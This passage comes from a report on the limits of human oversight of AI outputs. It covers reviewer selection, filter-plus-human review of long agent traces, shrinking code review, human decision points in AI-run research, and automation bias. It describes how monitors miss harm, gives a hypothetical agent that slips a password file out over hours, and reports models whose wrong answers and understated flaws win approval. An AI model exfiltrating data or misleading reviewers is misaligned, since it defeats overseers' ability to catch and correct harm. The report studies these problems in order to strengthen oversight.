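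The AI's weaknesses also change, which is a harder problem. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice items and dismissed those who did badly or agreed with everything, keeping 35 of 45 for the story questions. The remaining evaluators still approved about two thirds of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model made fewer of the common errors that people look for first, so reviewers who had learned to find those errors would have found fewer of them, though the program could still be wrong. Developers would therefore need to retest reviewers after each round of model training, using the new model's outputs and answers established by a stronger check than the one used in training.

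## Reviewing the work of AI agents under limits of time and attention

In most of the experiments described so far, a judge assessed one short item at a time, such as a sentence, a question or a small program. An AI agent that works for hours leaves a record of thousands of actions, nearly all of them harmless, and its reviewer has to find the few that aren't. Sometimes no single action looks wrong. An agent might copy a password file into a folder of logs early in a task and upload the folder hours later. A reviewer would have to remember the first step to understand the second.

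### Filtering 10,000 actions

Reviewers can save time by having an AI choose what they read. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. An AI filter flags nine of the harmful actions and about 100 (1%) of the harmless ones. A person takes one minute to judge an action, recognises 80% of harmful actions and wrongly reports 2% of harmless ones.

| | Actions a person reads | Hours | Harmful actions found | Harmless actions reported |
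|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Human alone | 10,000 | 167 | 8 | 200 |
| Filter, then human | 109 | 1.8 | about 7 | 2 |

Combining the filter with a human takes about 1% of the time of a full review and raises almost no false alarms, but it finds the fewest harmful actions because the filter and the human each miss some. Compared with blocking everything the filter flags, adding the human prevents 98 false alarms and lets through about 1.8 more harmful actions. Leaving aside the human's time, adding the human is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is less than about 54 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

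The figure of about seven assumes that human and AI errors are unrelated. A person who would recognise eight of the ten harmful actions finds seven if the filter drops one of those eight, and eight if it drops one they would have missed. This design therefore wastes any skill people have at noticing what the filter misses, because they never see those actions. They could also find fewer than seven if the filter mostly flags kinds of harm that people find hard to recognise.

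Reading a random sample of the other 9,891 actions is an inefficient way to look for the harmful action that the filter missed. A sample of 500 takes more than eight hours to read and has only a 5% chance of including it. In the same time, the person could read the 500 actions that the filter ranked as next most suspicious, which is better if the filter only narrowly missed the harmful one. If the filter scored it as completely harmless, neither method is likely to work.

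One minute per action is also optimistic when the reviewer needs to understand what came before. Contractors in OpenAI's CriticGPT study spent about 50 minutes reviewing each short program. At that rate, even the 109 flagged items would take about 91 hours.

### Code review at a company where AI writes most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how human review changes when output grows quickly. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 proposed code changes. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed.

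By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of proposed changes as AI-written, and there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
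| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these percentages start from the same months as the 3.1-fold growth, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, slightly more than the growth in reviewers, while the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People still wrote detailed reviews, but they couldn't write enough to keep up with the number of changes.

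Reviewers approved most of the extra work without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it silently, so the number of silent approvals doesn't directly measure inattention.

He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

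The study can't test complementarity because it had no AI-only condition and nobody counted the bugs that human and automated reviewers missed. It also covers only one company, which encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so human review may decline more slowly elsewhere.

Human review appears to be declining in AI research too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and receive fewer human review comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, an AI that helps people judge hard items would solve only part of the problem.

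They propose checking people's understanding of a sample of the work. Independent auditors would choose a component or experiment and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. These checks would reveal when a team had been approving work it didn't understand, but they wouldn't find a rare error in work the auditors didn't select.

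### Human decisions at three points in AI-run research

Instead of checking every action, people can make the few decisions on which the rest of the work depends. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with AI agents that produce complete social science studies. The agents choose a question, analyse a dataset and write a paper. In one version, they did everything without human approval. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person made three decisions:

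1. Which research question to pursue.
2. Whether the method could support a claim about cause and effect, decided before the final estimates were visible.
3. Whether to approve the paper for publication.

Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 100 times, 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts judged the results without being told which version had produced them. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of the other runs.

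That comparison combines the effect of human decisions with the effect of using fixed programs. Another 80 runs on two of the datasets separated them, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Failure rate | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data and statistics | 45% | 70% |

Human decisions lowered the failure rate by an average of 20 points across the two rows, with a margin of error of about 21 points. They probably helped, but the evidence is much weaker than the drop from 72% to 16% suggests.

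Zhu and colleagues also counted failures in a way that favours human decisions. If the person refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but a person who rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions lacked a credible basis for their causal claim, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because the person had stopped them, so the system's results owe more to withholding bad studies than to producing good ones.

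In one run, the agents tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. They compared rural residents with urban ones, assuming that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme. A statistical test showed that the trends already differed before the scheme began. Early AI drafts understated the problem, and after several rounds of AI review the person refused to publish. The person didn't need to read every line of code, because a fixed program had run the test and the result was in the record.

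This is the only one of this section's four studies of realistic review that uses an expert standard to compare a human-AI system with AI alone. It therefore provides some evidence that people can improve on the AI's work. However, it had no condition in which people did the research without AI, so it can't establish that the combination was better than either alone. The researchers also didn't measure how long the human decisions took, so we can't calculate how much human time was spent per prevented failure.

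### How people use limited review time

Reviewers may not know how to oversee a task they are used to doing themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), 12 people with grading experience took part in workshops in groups of three. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later described this as inefficient and said they couldn't have finished that way. One participant said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they fell back into old habits. Several felt bored, frustrated or useless.

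Participants suggested checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where a few points decided whether a student passed. Some suggested starting with the grades in which the AI had least confidence. Others preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant but wouldn't necessarily find more errors.

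The groups then designed review screens on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to decide every one. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. These ideas are plausible but untested. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the AI's grades were or how many errors people caught, so we can't tell from the workshops whether checking a subset works better or whether people improved on the AI.

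The opposite problem is that people may judge the AI's report without checking the work behind it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to critique a paper that an AI conference had rejected. Four researchers then assessed the critique and rated the paper from 1 to 10. Reading the paper was optional.

All four reviewers found this easier than an ordinary review, but two never opened the paper. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, much closer together than the conference reviewers' 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have drawn everyone towards the same borderline rating. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all four relied on the same critique.

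ChatGPT also rated the paper based on its own critique and gave it an 8. This AI-only rating can't be used to test complementarity because the study used only one paper, which had no known correct rating. The study suggests that reviewers can feel less burdened without doing the checking that made the original task difficult. Three of the four reviewers thought the new process improved their work. The one who disagreed had read the paper and worried that the AI's critique might be biased.

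Larger studies of peer review suggest that people would add something if they read the papers themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used assessments by 45 scientists, criticisms from one human and one AI reviewer overlapped by 5.1%, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. About 82% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct. A human and an AI reviewing separately therefore raise a wider range of criticisms than two AI reviewers do.

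But people don't always use the AI's contribution. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after an AI conference added AI reviews to its usual process. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and nearly half said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. The survey measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviews or the people were right.

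### Attention when the AI is usually right

As an AI becomes more reliable, each careful check is less likely to find an error but takes just as long. Suppose a reviewer approves 50 items without reading them. If the AI is right on 80% of items, the reviewer will almost certainly approve some errors. If it is right on 99%, there is a 61% chance that all 50 are correct. Even a reviewer who learns about every mistake can therefore skip many checks before anything goes wrong. In practice, reviewers often never learn what they missed, so nothing discourages them from skipping checks.

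A filter only partly solves this problem. In the example with 10,000 actions, it raised the harmful share of what the human reads from 0.1% to about 8%. The rest of its flags were false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed 30 in a row may not look closely at the next. The assumed 80% detection rate could then fall, and it would probably fall further for someone who had to read all 10,000 actions.

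Researchers recognised the broader problem long before language models. Bodkin et al. cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that more automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's own abilities decline. He et al. cite later automation research warning that people come to rely on a system too much when they can't keep up with it. Persuasive explanations can also cause over-reliance, but a reviewer who can't keep up can miss even an obvious error simply by not looking.

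Newer experiments suggest that using AI can also weaken the skills people need for review. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiments covered people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

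Making people answerable for their decisions may help them stay attentive. In a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system. Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to have a similar effect on AI researchers, but they haven't tested this. Even an accountable reviewer will have to skip most of the checking if they have only 15 seconds per item.

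Developers can also maintain reviewers' attention by planting harmful actions among the real ones. Adding 20 to the 109 flagged actions would raise the harmful share from 8% to 22% and take only 20 more minutes to review. It would also show how often the reviewer catches planted actions, although with only 20 of them, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Planting 200 over ten such reviews would reduce the margin to about six points. To also measure how many harmful actions the filter drops, developers would have to plant them before filtering.

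Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. The duty covers systems that grade students, like the one in the workshops, but not every coding agent. It doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

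Jain and colleagues think Article 14 implies complementarity, which is a more demanding requirement than awareness that an AI can be misleading. The raters in their fact-checking study had read warnings that the AI could be misleading, but many still accepted its wrong verdicts.
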